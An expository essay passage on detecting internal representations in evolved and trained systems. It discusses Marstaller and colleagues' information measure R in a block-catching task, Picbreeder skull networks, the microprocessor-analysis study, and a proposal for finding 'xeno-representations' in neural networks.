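where E is the state of the world, S is the sensor readings, M is the system's internal states, and H is Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain someone would be about the world after reading only the sensors. The second is how uncertain they would be after reading the internal states too. The difference, R, is what the internal states add. A camera scores zero, because its internal states depend entirely on the light it is receiving.

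Suppose that a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and that the current sensor readings are the same in both cases. The direction is then one bit of missing information:

| What the internal state does | Uncertainty after reading the sensors | Uncertainty after reading both | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Records the direction, correctly nine times out of ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
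| Always records the direction correctly | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The second row allows for error. Marstaller and colleagues consider this an important feature of representations, which can be wrong about the world.

### Catching small blocks

They tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The world was a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges joined. Blocks fell diagonally, and the agent moved left or right along the bottom row. Its four sensors pointed upwards, with a blind spot two squares wide in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings revealed a block's size, and no single reading revealed its direction. A successful agent therefore had to combine readings from different moments.

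Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes: neural networks with evolvable connections, and networks of logic gates called Markov brains. They ran 200 evolutionary lineages of each kind for 10,000 generations and tested each agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 runs. None of the neural networks did, although the best made the right decision in 77 of the 80 trials.

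Average performance and average R both rose over the generations, and the Markov brains ended higher on both. The internal states carried less information about the present state of the world than about its state two steps earlier. That makes sense, because an agent needs at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving.

Two quantities that both increase over thousands of generations will appear related even if neither affects the other, so comparing finished agents is a better test. The Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is compatible with no relationship. In an earlier experiment, neural networks with fixed connections improved while their R stayed roughly constant.

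The measure may have missed information in the neural networks. Their internal nodes take values between −1 and 1, but the researchers recorded only whether each value was below zero. They argue that this doesn't bias R, but their proof applies to very fine divisions of the scale, not to a division into two.

R also shows that information is present but not that the agent uses it. A node could record a block's direction without affecting any movement. To check whether a node is used, Marstaller and colleagues describe holding it on or off and seeing whether performance changes.

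A high R would not rule out a table like Block's either. His machine must track the conversation so far to find the right place in its list, so its internal state carries plenty of information beyond the latest sentence. A table with 1,600 entries, one for each step of the 80 trials, could play the catching game perfectly and have a high R. An experimenter could expose the table by widening the grid or changing the sizes of the blocks.

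### Success without a stored model

Randall Beer had evolved agents for an earlier version of the task, in which circles and diamonds fell straight down. He explained their success through the coupled dynamics of network, body and world. An agent's movement changes what it senses, this input changes the state of its network, and that state produces the next movement. In his account, the whole loop explains the agent's success, and no part of it has to contain a model of the falling object.

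According to Marstaller and colleagues, Beer's task doesn't require memory. The agent's network can settle into one of several stable states, called attractors. Each kind of object has its own attractor, and the agent stays or moves away depending on which attractor its network is in.

An agent's position in the world can even serve as its memory. An agent with no internal state beyond its current readings might move right whenever it senses a diamond and otherwise stay still. Once it has moved clear, its sensors detect nothing and its R is zero, yet it is in the right place because of what it sensed earlier.

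A criterion that required representations would miss this agent's success. Adams, who thinks real cognition requires representations, would accept that result, but James's test doesn't require them. The agent would move away again if someone pushed it back under the diamond, but it would stay there and fail if someone hid the diamond while it was still underneath. A representation would help only when the diamond was hidden. Having one is therefore good evidence that an agent can deal with things it can't currently sense, but not every kind of problem-solving requires it.

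The two approaches can also describe the same agent. If Beer's network stays in the diamond attractor after its sensors stop detecting the diamond, its state carries information that the sensors no longer supply, so R is above zero. An experimenter could test whether the network does this by briefly switching off the sensors.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block imagined two systems with the same behaviour but different internal workings. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a real pair. One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Visitors had no set target, so someone whose picture of an egg mutated into a teapot could continue with the teapot.

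A small neural network drew each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. An observer can also make a picture of each internal neuron's activity and see how the network builds up the result.

Kumar and colleagues chose a network that draws a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a copy of the layout random connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same colours, and the skull it draws looks identical to the original.

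| | Bred by people | Trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right symmetry | Appears early and continues through the layers | Appears only in the final layer |
| Patterns inside | Organised, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth | A patchwork with little resemblance to a skull |
| Effect of changing one connection | Often a sensible variation, such as a taller mouth or a wink | A distortion that usually breaks the symmetry |

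Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network draws the two sides of the skull by separate means, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so no test of outputs alone can tell them apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can match in everything an observer records and still differ under intervention.

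Being able to draw a skull doesn't make either network intelligent. Kumar and colleagues think the difference between the networks matters for what each can learn or create next. Their experiments with single connections support this for new skulls. A more direct test would train both networks on the same new target, such as a skull with a wider mouth, and compare how much training each needed.

The trained network might have looked disorganised only because of how the researchers combined its neurons' activity, so they tried another way of combining it and also changed many connections at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still produced meaningful variations. The researchers found the same general contrast in two other Picbreeder images they examined in depth.

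The bred network grew from smaller ones, without a fixed target, and depended on human choices. Any of these might explain its organisation, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution usually produces tidier networks than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to produce disorganised networks too.

The human choices matter especially for recognising unfamiliar intelligence. Picbreeder's visitors kept pictures that interested them, which favoured lineages whose mutations produced recognisable variations. That may be why a connection controls something people can name, such as a mouth. In a world like Tierra, where nobody chooses which programs survive, selection might still favour good organisation, but there is less reason to expect its parts to match human ideas.

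### Having every part of the answer

The makers of an evolved program can record everything inside it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such access would help by treating a classic microprocessor as an organism and applying popular methods of analysis from neuroscience. They chose a microprocessor because engineers already understand it at every level, so they could check the results. The methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

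This shows that those methods can fail to explain a system even with complete data, though it doesn't prove that nobody could work out an unfamiliar machine. With an evolved system, there is also no designer's account to check an explanation against, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Researchers could reduce this risk by first testing their methods on systems of similar size that they had designed themselves.

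Eight logical rules describe everything that one of Marstaller and colleagues' perfect Markov brains does, but they don't always make clear what each node is for. One rule turns node 6 on if the first sensor is on or node 6 is already on, unless node 4 is on. Node 6 is easy to understand as a simple memory that the sensor sets and node 4 clears. Another rule lists five alternative conditions involving seven nodes, and the purpose of the node it controls is much harder to work out. Information about a single feature of the world is also often spread over several nodes.

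Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that people don't understand them at a fundamental level even when they can see the rules. Thompson had a similar problem with his circuit. He could find out which cells mattered but could not fully explain how they timed a wave.

### Distinctions without a human name

To measure R, Marstaller and colleagues had to choose which features of the world to look for, and they picked four: whether any sensor was on, which side the block was on, how big it was, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. A network that used some other feature could have a representation that their measure did not detect.

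In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a large language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, and think the question applies to neural networks in general. Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and search the model for something that matches. The familiar concepts they keep finding may therefore reflect how they search more than what the model contains.

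Pierucci and colleagues add a counting argument that some of the distinctions a network could make must lack a finite description. In an idealised network with infinitely many internal states, every way of dividing the states into two groups is a possible distinction. All finite descriptions can be listed in order, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every such division, so there are more distinctions than descriptions.

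Real computers have a finite number of states, so every distinction between those states can be described, but the description may be far too long to use. In a Markov brain with 12 nodes besides its sensors, those nodes have 4,096 possible states, which can be divided into two groups in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ways, a number with 1,234 digits. Only about 10³⁰¹ descriptions are 1,000 bits or shorter, so almost none of the divisions have one that short.

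But almost all of these divisions are arbitrary, and no network would use them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts. The argument is even weaker for distinctions that a network does use, because its program is already a description of how it computes them. For the Markov brain, that description needs only eight rules. People might still lack a short or familiar account of what a distinction means.

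Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure reliably in many contexts.
- Changing it alters the model's later computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

They write the second condition as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

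where Z is the internal structure, Y is some measurable result, and "do" means that the researcher sets Z directly instead of waiting for it to change. Forcing any large change on a network may disrupt it, so they recommend comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. To guard against chance findings, they also want researchers to choose the structure and the result on one set of data and test them on another.

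Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments and give only hypothetical examples. One example is a structure that makes a model treat several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable. Researchers could confirm this by swapping the states and checking that the later results stayed the same, even if they couldn't say what the states had in common.

The third condition is the weakest, because failing to find a meaning doesn't show that there is none, just as failing to find a short program for an object doesn't show that it is complex. People can also acquire new concepts. If researchers learned to predict when a mysterious structure became active and what it would do, they might come to understand it well enough to name it. Pierucci and colleagues allow that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

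An observer can learn a lot about whether something has been overlooked from the first two conditions alone. In the catching task, an experimenter could record whether a node was on at each of the 1,600 steps, without choosing any features beforehand. If forcing the node on or off changed which blocks the agent caught, they would know the node mattered. They could then look for what the steps that turned it on had in common. If no short description fitted, they could still use the list of steps to predict when the node would turn on in the same trials, but not in a new world.
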